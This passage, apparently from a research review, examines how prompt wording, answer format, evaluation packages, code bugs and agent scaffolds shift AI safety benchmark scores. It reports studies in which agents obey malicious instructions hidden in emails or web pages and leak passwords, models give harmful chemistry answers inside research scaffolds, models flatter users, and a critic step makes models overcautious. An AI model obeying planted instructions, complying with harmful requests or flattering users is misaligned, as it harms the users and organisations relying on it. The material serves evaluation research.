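Some of these answers would have changed on a rerun anyway. Gan and colleagues measured this on a smaller set of 320 combinations. The answer changed in 10.5% of them across three different wordings, and in 6.3% across three identical calls. Rewording therefore added about 4 percentage points. The 17.1% is higher partly because five attempts give an answer more chances to change than three.

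Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity attributed to models. They tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On ARC, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's score ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers counted the model's most probable option as its answer. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, but it fell to half a point when a second model judged whether the written answer was correct. Sclar and colleagues also relied mainly on probabilities, which may have inflated the largest gaps they found.

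Some sensitivity remains even with better scoring. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was still correct under some templates and wrong under others. As with reruns, most of these changes presumably cancel out in the average score. Rigid scoring is also less likely to explain the result in *BiAxisBias*, because the models had to write their choice in a fixed field.

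The remedy is harder to apply to safety tests. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* could compare each answer with a known correct one, but a safety judge often has to decide what counts as harmful without such a reference. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions moved DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate from 13.3% to 37.5%.

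### The same items with and without answer options

Gringras gave five models the same 220 items in two formats. In the multiple-choice version, the model saw the options and a program extracted its choice. In the open-ended version, the model saw no options and a judge model graded its reply with a separate rubric for each benchmark.

Each model answered every item twice in each format, once directly and once through four calls. Three of those calls each received the full question, and the fourth combined their answers. This gives 4,400 observations (220 × 5 × 2 × 2). The extra calls made almost no difference to the total number of safe or correct answers, so the table combines the direct and four-call results.

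| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Factual recall about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

The last two benchmarks, MMLU and factual recall, have no safety content and serve as comparisons. MMLU scores were higher with answer options than without them. Guessing could explain much of this gap, since a model that knows 76.2% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 82%. Three open-ended questions also still referred to the missing options, and excluding them reduced the gap in direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points. Factual recall has too few items to show whether the options helped or hurt, as the 95% interval for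 the difference runs from −16 to +15 points.

The BBQ gap comes mostly from questions that the passage answers. On these 28 items, the models were right 91.1% of the time with answer options and 99.3% in the open-ended format. On the other 32, where the right answer is that the passage does not say, the gap was about 2 points. More frequent "cannot tell" answers therefore explain little of the higher open-ended score.

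The sycophancy gap varied widely between models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 pp |

GPT-5.2 scores best in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other. Gringras suggests that models may agree with the user more often when the agreeing answer is listed as an option, but the experiment did not test this.

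The graders could also account for part of the gap. Extraction failed in only 10 of the 2,200 multiple-choice records, so it cannot explain much. The judge could matter more. It labelled 373 of the 700 open-ended sycophancy answers as resisting the user, compared with 236 in the multiple-choice version. To produce the whole gap, it would have had to pass 137 answers wrongly, more than a third of those it passed. That seems unlikely, but smaller errors could still explain some of the difference. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient labels, but it was done by a language model and did not cover sycophancy. Gringras attributes the gaps to the whole protocol, not to a change in the models' underlying safety.

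*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) used the same bias score for every answer format on 360 BBQ items, which makes the comparison cleaner. It tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and used a fourth to sort the free-text answers into the original multiple-choice categories. Across these items and a set of opinion-survey questions, the paper found that the format substantially changed the results and reversed some rankings.

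In one of their examples, Gemma 3 12B gave inconsistent answers in different formats. The example extends the BBQ item about the maths lesson with a sentence explaining that the girl finds the class too easy, while the boy is afraid of failing. When asked who is bad at maths, the model picked "undetermined" from a list but wrote "the boy" when it answered freely. On a five-point scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at maths.

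Even with one formula, Merzlyakova and colleagues had to decide which answers were equivalent. An agreement scale has no "unknown" option, so they treated its midpoint as "unknown". A model that chooses the midpoint because it half agrees would then look unbiased.

### Do models only look aligned when they write freely?

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, found a much larger gap in older models and drew a stronger conclusion from it. They gave 14 models matched safety questions in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. On average, the models answered 95% of the open-ended questions safely but passed only 51% of the multiple-choice ones. Baichuan2-13B scored 100% and 45%.

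Wang and colleagues argue that safety training taught the models the style of a safe reply but not which content is safe, so the models fail when they have to choose. To check that multiple choice was not just too hard, the researchers also tested science questions, where the average gap was only about 5 points. ChatGLM2-6B answered 71% of the multiple-choice science questions correctly but passed only 17% of the safety ones.

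They then trained ChatGLM2-6B and MOSS on the safe answers to the open-ended questions. Both models reached 100% on those questions, but on the multiple-choice versions ChatGLM2-6B rose by only 12 points and MOSS fell by 4. Learning to give safe replies did not teach these models to pick the safe option.

However, the scoring rules make the original gap hard to interpret. A model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose correctly in every order the researchers presented the options, while GPT-4 judged the free-text answers. With two options in two orders, random guessing would pass 25% of the time. A model that always picks the same letter would fail every question, as would one that always prefers the harmful answer. Wang and colleagues mention the swapping rule only for the safety questions, so they may have scored the science test less strictly.

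Gringras found a gap in the same direction with newer models, but it was much smaller on most benchmarks and almost absent for GPT-5.2 on sycophancy. Neither study shows that only one of the formats reveals a model's true values. Free text is closer to what a chatbot's users see, but Wang and colleagues point out that choosing safely matters for agents, which often have to decide between actions. A model that writes safe replies but chooses unsafe options may be acceptable as a chatbot and dangerous as an agent. The format can also change within a single product, because some agent scaffolds drop the answer options.

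### What does an average over prompts mean?

Averaging over many prompts makes a score depend less on any one of them, and can do so without requiring more responses. Gan and colleagues compared ways to choose 200 responses per model from a larger collection with 360 templates, which differed in wording, task, role, perspective and tone. When all 200 responses used the same template, the score differed from the average of the full collection by 10.6 points. Drawing the responses at random from the whole collection reduced the error to 1.9 points. Making sure that every type of template was included gave a similar error of 1.75 points.

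The single template does badly because its effect is present in every response and never averages out. If T is the standard deviation of template effects and S that of individual responses, the variance of the error is roughly

T²/k + S²/n

for k templates and n responses. With T = 10 points, S = 30 points and 200 responses, the standard deviation of the error is 10.2 points for one template, 3.8 for ten and 2.2 for 200.

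This makes the average more precise, but its meaning still depends on which templates went into it. Gan and colleagues weighted their 18 types of template equally to cover a broad range, not because users meet them equally often, and they say the result is not a ground truth. In some other fields, researchers can check an average against an outside standard. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) found that for most of the models it tested, the average score over 58 prompts matched such a standard better than the score from any single prompt. Safety tests rarely have such a standard, so a stable average could be consistently wrong. For instance, if every template offers a list of options, averaging will not show what the model writes without one.

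An average over prompt templates can hide the case that matters most, as can an average of safety costs over simulated floors. If a model gives harmful replies 2% of the time under nine templates and 40% of the time under a tenth, the average is 5.8%, but a company that uses the tenth template in its product needs to know about the 40%. Anyone worried about attackers needs to know it too, because attackers can try several wordings and keep the one that works.

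Evaluators can report more than the average. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, also gives each model's best score over several prompts and a combined score. The best score makes sense when measuring ability, because a developer can choose the prompt that works best. For harmful compliance, the worst result is usually more relevant. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range, but a range tends to widen as evaluators try more prompts, so ranges are only comparable between studies that tried similar numbers of prompts.

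Averaging over answer formats is harder to justify than averaging over wordings. The two pooled sycophancy scores average 43.5%, but that figure doesn't describe how a model behaves either when it chooses from a list or when it writes freely. An evaluator who knows how a product will be used could test it in the format it will use, with its real system prompt, and vary only the wording that users control.

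## Do different evaluation packages report the same score for the same benchmark?

Evaluation packages often report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. When researchers ran one model through three popular packages with matching settings, its score on a truthfulness benchmark ranged from 46% to 68%. Packages differ in how they present the questions and determine which answer the model chose. These differences can be reasonable, but some of the largest score gaps come from bugs.

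### Three ways to score one question

Suppose a multiple-choice test includes the question "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" The options are (A) "Yes", (B) "No, it is too narrow" and (C) "Only at sunrise", and B is correct. The probabilities in this example are invented.

One way to score the item is to give the model the question and calculate how likely it is to continue with the full text of each option. The model has a 60% chance of starting with "No" and a 30% chance of starting with "Yes", so it favors the right answer. But it could continue in many ways after "No", and the chance that it continues with the exact words of option B is only 10%. The likelihood of B is therefore 6% (0.6 × 0.1), which is lower than that of A, so the harness picks A.

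Another way is to list the options in the prompt and compare only the probabilities of the letters. The model gives A 15%, B 20% and C 25%, perhaps because it favours the letter C. The harness picks C and ignores the other 40%, which the model gives to the word "The".

The harness can also let the model write an answer and then extract a letter from it. With greedy decoding, the model starts with "The", the most likely fragment, and writes "The wall is too narrow to see from that far away, so the answer is B", from which the harness extracts B.

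| What the harness compares | A | B (correct) | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the full answer text | 30% | 6% | 0.1% | A |
| Likelihood of the option letter | 15% | 20% | 25% | C |
| Letter extracted from the written answer | – | found | – | B |

Small differences within each method can also change the result. Full-text scoring favours short answers, because every extra fragment multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. Some harnesses correct for length by taking the average probability per fragment. Option B has six fragments, counting the comma, so its average is 63% (the sixth root of 0.06), which is higher than A's. With written answers, the result depends on the extraction rule, as it did for the ten saved answers in the earlier BBQ-style example.

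These differences caused a public dispute in 2023 over Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models. The leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA-65B about 49% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, while Meta had published about 63%. Hugging Face found three implementations of MMLU in use. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, and HELM checked which letter the model generated. The leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, which compared the likelihoods of the full answers.

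LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with both the original code and HELM. Falcon-40B, then at the top of the leaderboard, scored about 4 points higher than LLaMA-65B in lm-evaluation-harness but about 7 points lower in HELM.

### One model in three packages

Li and colleagues found gaps of a similar size on two of the benchmarks they use to study safety. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect AI. Each run had the same nominal setup, with 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, no solved examples, 300 questions and the same random seed.

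| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 pp |
| BBQ | – | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 pp |

The BBQ comparison covers only two packages because that version of lm-evaluation-harness did not include BBQ. HELM gave a lower score than Inspect on TruthfulQA but a much higher one on BBQ, so neither package consistently gives higher scores, and adding a fixed amount to one package's scores would not convert them into the other's.

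Li and colleagues stress that the packages measure different things under the same benchmark name. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness ranks the full text of the official answers. Inspect ranks the option letters and then looks up which letter stands for the true answer. HELM, as they describe it, joins the question and options into one text and ranks the candidates by likelihood. The chat templates differ too. To measure how much each difference contributes, the researchers would have had to rewrite the tasks in all three packages.

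Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions. If the draws were random, this explains little of the gap, because scores from two samples of that size would typically differ by only about 4 points. The draws might matter more on BBQ if one package selected mostly questions that the passage answers.

The scoring method alone could produce gaps this large. In Li and colleagues' own harness, switching from extracted text to answer probabilities while keeping everything else fixed changed the same model's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points.

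Larger models are not necessarily less affected. In a small follow-up, Li and colleagues tried two templates and two scoring methods on larger versions of two of their models. For Qwen2.5, moving from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters reduced the gap between the best and worst scores from 35 to 7 points on XSTest but increased it from 49 to 63 points on TruthfulQA. The other model family, Yi-1.5, showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

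A developer could therefore publish the model, benchmark, temperature and number of examples, and another laboratory could match all four and still get a score that differs by 20 points. A useful reporting format also has to name the evaluation package and its version.

Some differences between packages matter less. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark for which it had found four different templates. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could easily be chance with only 198 questions. Epoch AI also found that the scores developers publish for this benchmark match independent runs. However, its gpt-oss experiment did not compare written answers with answer probabilities, the change that had such a large effect on TruthfulQA.

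### When several institutes test the same model

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot from late 2024 in which government institutes from the US, UK and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The aim was to compare testing methods, so the institutes accepted benchmarks that were already too easy for the best models.

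For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples. Their results still differed by more than 5 points. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers and how long they let the model write.

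Correcting the test code raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%, and cut its error rate by almost two thirds. An institute working alone might have published the original score, since 89.9% is plausible.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. This benchmark includes questions that the given text cannot answer, to test whether the model makes something up. The US institute asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. It scored 82.7 on F1, the accuracy measure used, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK, which both used basic instructions and no reasoning. The gap was not due to a bug. The US result shows what the model can do with a carefully prepared prompt, while the other two are probably closer to what a casual user would see.

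*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the network's second exercise, which tested two open models in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests for all ten, so the exercise did not compare institutes in this way.

The third exercise moved on to agents. The UK, the EU and Australia tested two models on computer-security challenges (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). They first ran the same baseline to make sure their setups were consistent, and then each varied different settings.

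The transcripts showed faults in the tests. In one challenge, both models failed all ten attempts, and the test machine could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. The instructions for another challenge called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

A keyword search found signs of problems with the test machine in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues say the affected challenges were still solvable by other routes, so these percentages don't measure how many failures the faults caused. A separate automated scan found failed internet connections in nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest challenges but in very few easy ones. The missing connection may have made those challenges harder, or agents may try the internet more often when they are stuck.

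Institutes in Singapore and South Korea each built a complete test system for the same scenarios to find out whether the choice of system affects the findings. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 12 routine office and personal tasks involving sensitive data. In both systems a language model played the user, but Korea's required the agent to call the user as a tool, while Singapore's passed messages between them automatically. An agent that often overlooks this tool might therefore ask fewer questions in Korea's system.

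The two institutes also had to decide how to score an agent that never reached the risky part of a task. An agent that fails to send an email, for example, cannot leak a password in it. Baek and colleagues leave such cases out of the safety percentage but report how often they happen. Suppose an agent reaches 10 of 100 risky steps and handles 9 of them safely. Its safety rate is 90%, but it would be 99% under a harness that counts every step without a leak as safe.

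### How cybersecurity scores depend on the code

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined how much such choices affect scores on tests of cybersecurity knowledge and skill. They audited eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions and ran ten models on them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four models specialised in cybersecurity. For each benchmark, they compared the documented method with the code its developers released. They tracked nine settings per benchmark, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone.

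The audit found 15 types of failure, spread over every stage of the test:

| Stage | Types of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Narrow coverage; wrong answer keys | In four benchmarks, over 95% of questions test factual recall |
| Prompt | Placeholder text that confuses models; instructions that conflict with the question; a template that does not suit a model | Models gave one answer to 10–33% of the questions that needed several |
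| Generation | Wrong stop signal; length limit too low; paper and code disagree on decoding | One paper specifies random sampling, but its code uses greedy decoding, a 40-point difference for one model |
| Extraction and scoring | Conflicting extraction rules; unreadable answers left out of the total; opposite scoring directions; dependence on prompting style | The same outputs score 0.3% or 80.0%, depending on how exactly they must match the answer |
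| Combining results | Answer probabilities versus written answers; different marking rules for similar tasks; percentages of different totals | A benchmark credits related hacker groups in one score but not in another |

The largest effects came from tests that did not work properly with a particular model. On RedSage-Bench, a model's output stops at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning that contains a line break, so its output stopped before it gave an answer. Its score rose by 85.9 points when Berriche and colleagues let it finish.

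SecEval limits answers to five tokens (words or parts of words). The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request returned an error message. The harness searched these messages for answer letters and found a few correct ones by chance, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. When the limit was raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. An evaluator who used the first score to judge whether GPT-5.4 could help hackers would greatly underestimate its ability.

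Errors can also inflate a score. On one CTI-Bench task, the harness could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and because the official rule ignores unreadable answers, the reported score was 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of Gemma-4's performance, since it scored 70.9% when the researchers changed the test so that they could read its answers.

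The typical effect was often much smaller. On RedSage-Bench, switching between scoring answer probabilities and scoring written answers changed the score by a median of 2.8 points across the eight affected models. But two strong models moved far in opposite directions, which reversed their ranking. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by answer probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%.

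To see how the choices affect rankings, Berriche and colleagues built a harness that applies the same rules to all eight benchmarks where the tasks allow. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on every benchmark, mostly because the new harness could parse its answers. Its rise explains some of the other movements, since each model it overtook dropped a place as a result.

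The models' order changed most on the computer-security part of MMLU, where the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47. All four specialised models fell three to seven places there. That test has only 100 questions, but these shifts almost always kept the same direction when the questions were resampled.

The new rankings are not necessarily the correct ones, because the harness uses a language model to extract and judge answers, and its scores depend partly on that model. The researchers also had to settle questions the benchmarks left open, such as whether a partly correct answer earns partial credit. Fixing SecEval's length limit clearly improves the test, but whether to give partial credit depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

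### New versions and hidden bugs

Scores can also change when developers update a package. After the 2023 dispute, the developers of lm-evaluation-harness changed its MMLU task to follow the benchmark's original code. Its MMLU scores from before the change are therefore not comparable with those from after it, even if everything else is the same. Li and colleagues' three-package comparison used a version of Inspect from August 2024, so scores from current versions of the packages may differ by more or less than 22 points.

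Li and colleagues had a similar problem with their own harness. A code review found eight errors, and after fixing them they reran the evaluations behind all 612 scores. The most serious error affected prompts longer than 2,048 tokens. The harness shortened these by cutting off the end, so the model saw several solved examples but not the question it had to answer. The corrected version removes the earliest examples instead.

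The corrections changed the average score of two models by a point or less, but raised the third, Yi-1.5-9B, by 3.5 points and changed one of its individual scores by 51 points. Another error had reversed the direction of the stereotype in 84% of the CrowS-Pairs items. This error did not affect the main results, because the CrowS-Pairs score measures only how strongly a model prefers one sentence in a pair over the other, not which one it prefers. A stable overall score is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

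The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the current name of the institutes' network, recommends numbering each version of an evaluation. In its example, the first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second with smaller adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. A change in the third number can still matter, because fixing a bug like the missing questions in Li and colleagues' prompts can move a score more than a new design does. The network also advises evaluators to record the exact code revision with every result.

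Even correct evaluation code can receive faulty output from the service that runs the model. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers and found that some returned empty or cut-off answers, or rejected requests when too many arrived. One provider never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench differ by 23 points between its own interface and a standard one.

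Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which lowers a score on a science test. On a safety test, a provider that often fails could instead make a model look more cautious than it is, because a judge might count an empty reply to a request for bomb-making instructions as safe.

Evaluators can catch many of these faults by reading the raw outputs, especially failures and strange answers. The network recommends starting with a small trial run and comparing the results with published scores. This comparison works best for large faults, such as the one behind GPT-5.4's 0.3%. It can also bias the results if evaluators look for bugs only when a score differs from the published one, because they will miss errors that move the score closer to it.

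Evaluators who save a model's outputs can correct some errors later. If the fault is in the extraction or scoring, as with Gemma-4's 100%, they can rescore the same answers without running the model again. If the fault is in the prompt or the length limit, they have to rerun the model, and by then the provider may have changed or withdrawn it.

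## Does placing a model inside an agent scaffold change its measured safety?

A scaffold can raise a model's safety score, lower it or barely change it. In a test of six models, two common scaffolds each lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. A third lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because it dropped the answer options from the questions. Some individual models' scores changed much more than these averages. When a test measures a dangerous ability such as hacking, a weak scaffold or a tight computing budget makes a model look safer than it is, because the model can't finish tasks it could otherwise do.

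### One question in three scaffolds

Gringras gave each model the same benchmark items directly and through three scaffolds. For example, one BBQ item asks whether a girl or a boy is bad at maths, and the correct option in its short version is "unknown". A model that gets this item directly sees the passage, the question and all three options in one prompt.

In ReAct, the model sees the same text and can also use a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt. It might search the passage for "maths", find nothing about either child's ability and choose "unknown". The loop can run up to five times, but it continues only if the model uses a tool. The models used a tool in 24% of the ReAct runs, so most runs were a single call with extra instructions.

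With the critic, the model might first answer "the boy". The critic has instructions to look for bias, flattery, factual errors and unsafe content, so it might object, and the model could then change its answer to "unknown".

In map-reduce, the first call splits the item into sub-questions, such as "What does the passage say about the children?" and "Which child is bad at maths?" Separate worker calls each answer one sub-question without receiving the original item. The second worker isn't told that "unknown" is an option, so it may well name a child. A final call receives the original item, the options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter.

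### Average effects

Gringras published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, though he later made changes, such as adding a sixth model. The test used 2,617 items from BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy set, and XSTest combined with OR-Bench. The October 2026 version covers 60,112 scored responses. It replaces a February version with 62,808, many of which he removed because the wrong version of Gemini had produced them. The estimate for map-reduce hardly changed between the two versions.

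| Set-up | Safe responses | Change from direct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 pp | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 pp | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 pp | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras decided in advance that a difference of up to 2 points in either direction was too small to matter. The differences for ReAct and the critic both fall within that margin. Map-reduce produces about one extra failure for every 14 items (1 ÷ 0.073), although this figure applies only to this mix of benchmarks.

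The critic's average effect is small because larger effects on individual benchmarks cancel out. The next table shows the change on each benchmark, in percentage points, for items with a scored response both with and without the scaffold.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
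| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic lowered accuracy on the longer BBQ items, in which the passage reveals the answer, from 84.9% to 67.9%, but raised it on the items with no answer from 96.8% to 98.6%. After the critic warned them about bias, the models seem to have chosen "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer. The overall score fell mostly because the models became too cautious rather than more prejudiced.

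In a follow-up experiment, Gringras tested whether the extra steps or the instructions cause the score changes, using several four-call chains that differed only in how strongly they told the model to check for bias or misconceptions. The mildest chain changed each model's BBQ score by less than 4 points. The strongest bias check lowered the BBQ score of all six models, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The strongest misconception check raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points. Two scaffolds that both include a critic could therefore give quite different scores if their instructions differ.

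The gain for map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench also doesn't necessarily mean that the scaffold makes models safer. Three quarters of the items are harmless requests, so a scaffold that makes models refuse less will usually raise the score. GPT-5.2 improved on the harmless requests, refusing 37.1% under map-reduce compared with 57.1% when asked directly. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the unsafe requests under map-reduce, down from 94.4% to 83.2%.

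### Why map-reduce lowers scores

To find out what the workers saw, Gringras recorded the prompts inside the scaffolds for three of the models. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts that started a map-reduce run, but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. (Some items, such as those in XSTest, have no options to begin with.)

He then tested a variant that gave every worker the options and told it to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items in each set-up:

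| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across all five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The variant also changed the workers' instructions, which may explain some of the recovery. Longer reasoning is unlikely to have caused the original loss, because when the models reasoned step by step and could see the whole question, their scores on a similar set of items changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

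Missing options can't lower scores by themselves, since models scored higher on TruthfulQA without them in the matched-format experiment. Scores probably fall because the final call has to convert the workers' free-text answers into a letter. That makes part of the 7.3 points an artefact of multiple-choice testing, because people who use a chatbot rarely supply a list of answers. But a scaffold that drops the options can also drop other content, such as a warning in the user's message, which would matter in real use.

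Not all commercial and open-source frameworks share this flaw. In LangChain's version of map-reduce, every worker also sees the original question. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek V3.2, that version lowered accuracy by 4 points, while Gringras's own version lowered it by 28. A LangChain set-up that reviewed the answer for bias in several steps lowered accuracy by 24 points, and an OpenAI Agents SDK set-up that passed the question from agent to agent lowered it by 6. With 50 items, 4 points is only two answers, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

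An error in the test code can look just like a scaffold effect. In an early run with these frameworks, the code that loaded the BBQ items left the answer options out of the prompt. As a result, no model ever chose "unknown", and the frameworks seemed to have made them all strongly biased.

### Opposite effects on different models

The average sycophancy score barely changed under map-reduce, but two models' scores changed a lot. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion.

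| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |

In this scaffold, Opus 4.6 drops from first place to third in resistance to flattery. A company that chose it for that trait and used it here would have been better off with GPT-5.2.

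The sub-questions may explain this. Opus 4.6 repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for half of the items, while Llama 4 did so for about a quarter. When Opus 4.6 repeated them, it resisted the user 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% otherwise. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the two groups contain different items, so this pattern doesn't establish the cause. Llama 4 also had much more room to improve. It agreed with the user on 89% of the items when asked directly, so almost anything that disturbed its answers would have raised its score.

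One person carried out the study and built the test code mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Small decisions in such code can favour a model without anyone intending it. For example, taking the last answer in a response instead of the first raised Llama 4's score on a set of BBQ items from 76.7% to 93.0%, because Llama 4 tends to reason aloud. When Opus 4.6's scores are excluded, the loss from map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the effects of ReAct and the critic are too small to distinguish from zero. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on those scores, but nobody has yet repeated the study with independently written code.

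The scaffolds were also simple. ReAct had no web search, email or file access, so its near-zero effect is weak evidence about agents that have these tools.

### Harmful requests and hidden instructions

Scaffolds built for real work can change safety much more. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside five scaffolds for scientific research. They tried each request three times and counted the attack as successful if at least one response was harmful. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate for plainly worded requests.

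| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses to 1 of 50 requests on its own and to 36 of 50 inside DrugAgent. Each request changes the score by 2 points, so chance could explain the small changes in the table but not the large ones.

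The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, held up well against these plain requests but did worse against an automated attacker that reworded each request based on the model's replies. That attack succeeded on 2% of requests without a scaffold and on 8% to 30% with one, although Lee and colleagues ran it only once. They don't know which part of a scaffold, such as the instructions, tools, extra context or repeated calls, causes the change. A language model judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones would work.

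An agent can also do harm when its user asks for nothing wrong. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, gave agents 128 ordinary tasks and hid a malicious instruction in the material for each, such as an email, a web page or a settings file. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the hidden instruction wanted, for instance by leaking a password. Four models ran in all three scaffolds:

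| Attack success rate | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. Bai and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds differ in how they show the model where a text came from and what the user has authorised.

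As in the data-leakage tests, an agent can look safe just because it never reached the risky part of its task. This may explain part of the result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which completed 94.5% of its tasks in OpenClaw but only 80.0% in Nanobot. It doesn't explain the result for GLM-5.2, which completed 95.3% in OpenClaw and 92.9% in Nanobot.

On average, the choice of model still mattered more than the choice of scaffold. Attack success rates ranged from 24% to 67% across models, averaged over the scaffolds, and from 33% to 55% across scaffolds, averaged over the models. *ActBench* (2026), another test of agents that encounter malicious content, also found smaller differences between scaffolds than between models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, attacks succeeded in at least 73.7% of malicious runs in every scaffold. A developer whose model follows hidden instructions is therefore unlikely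 to solve the problem just by switching scaffolds.

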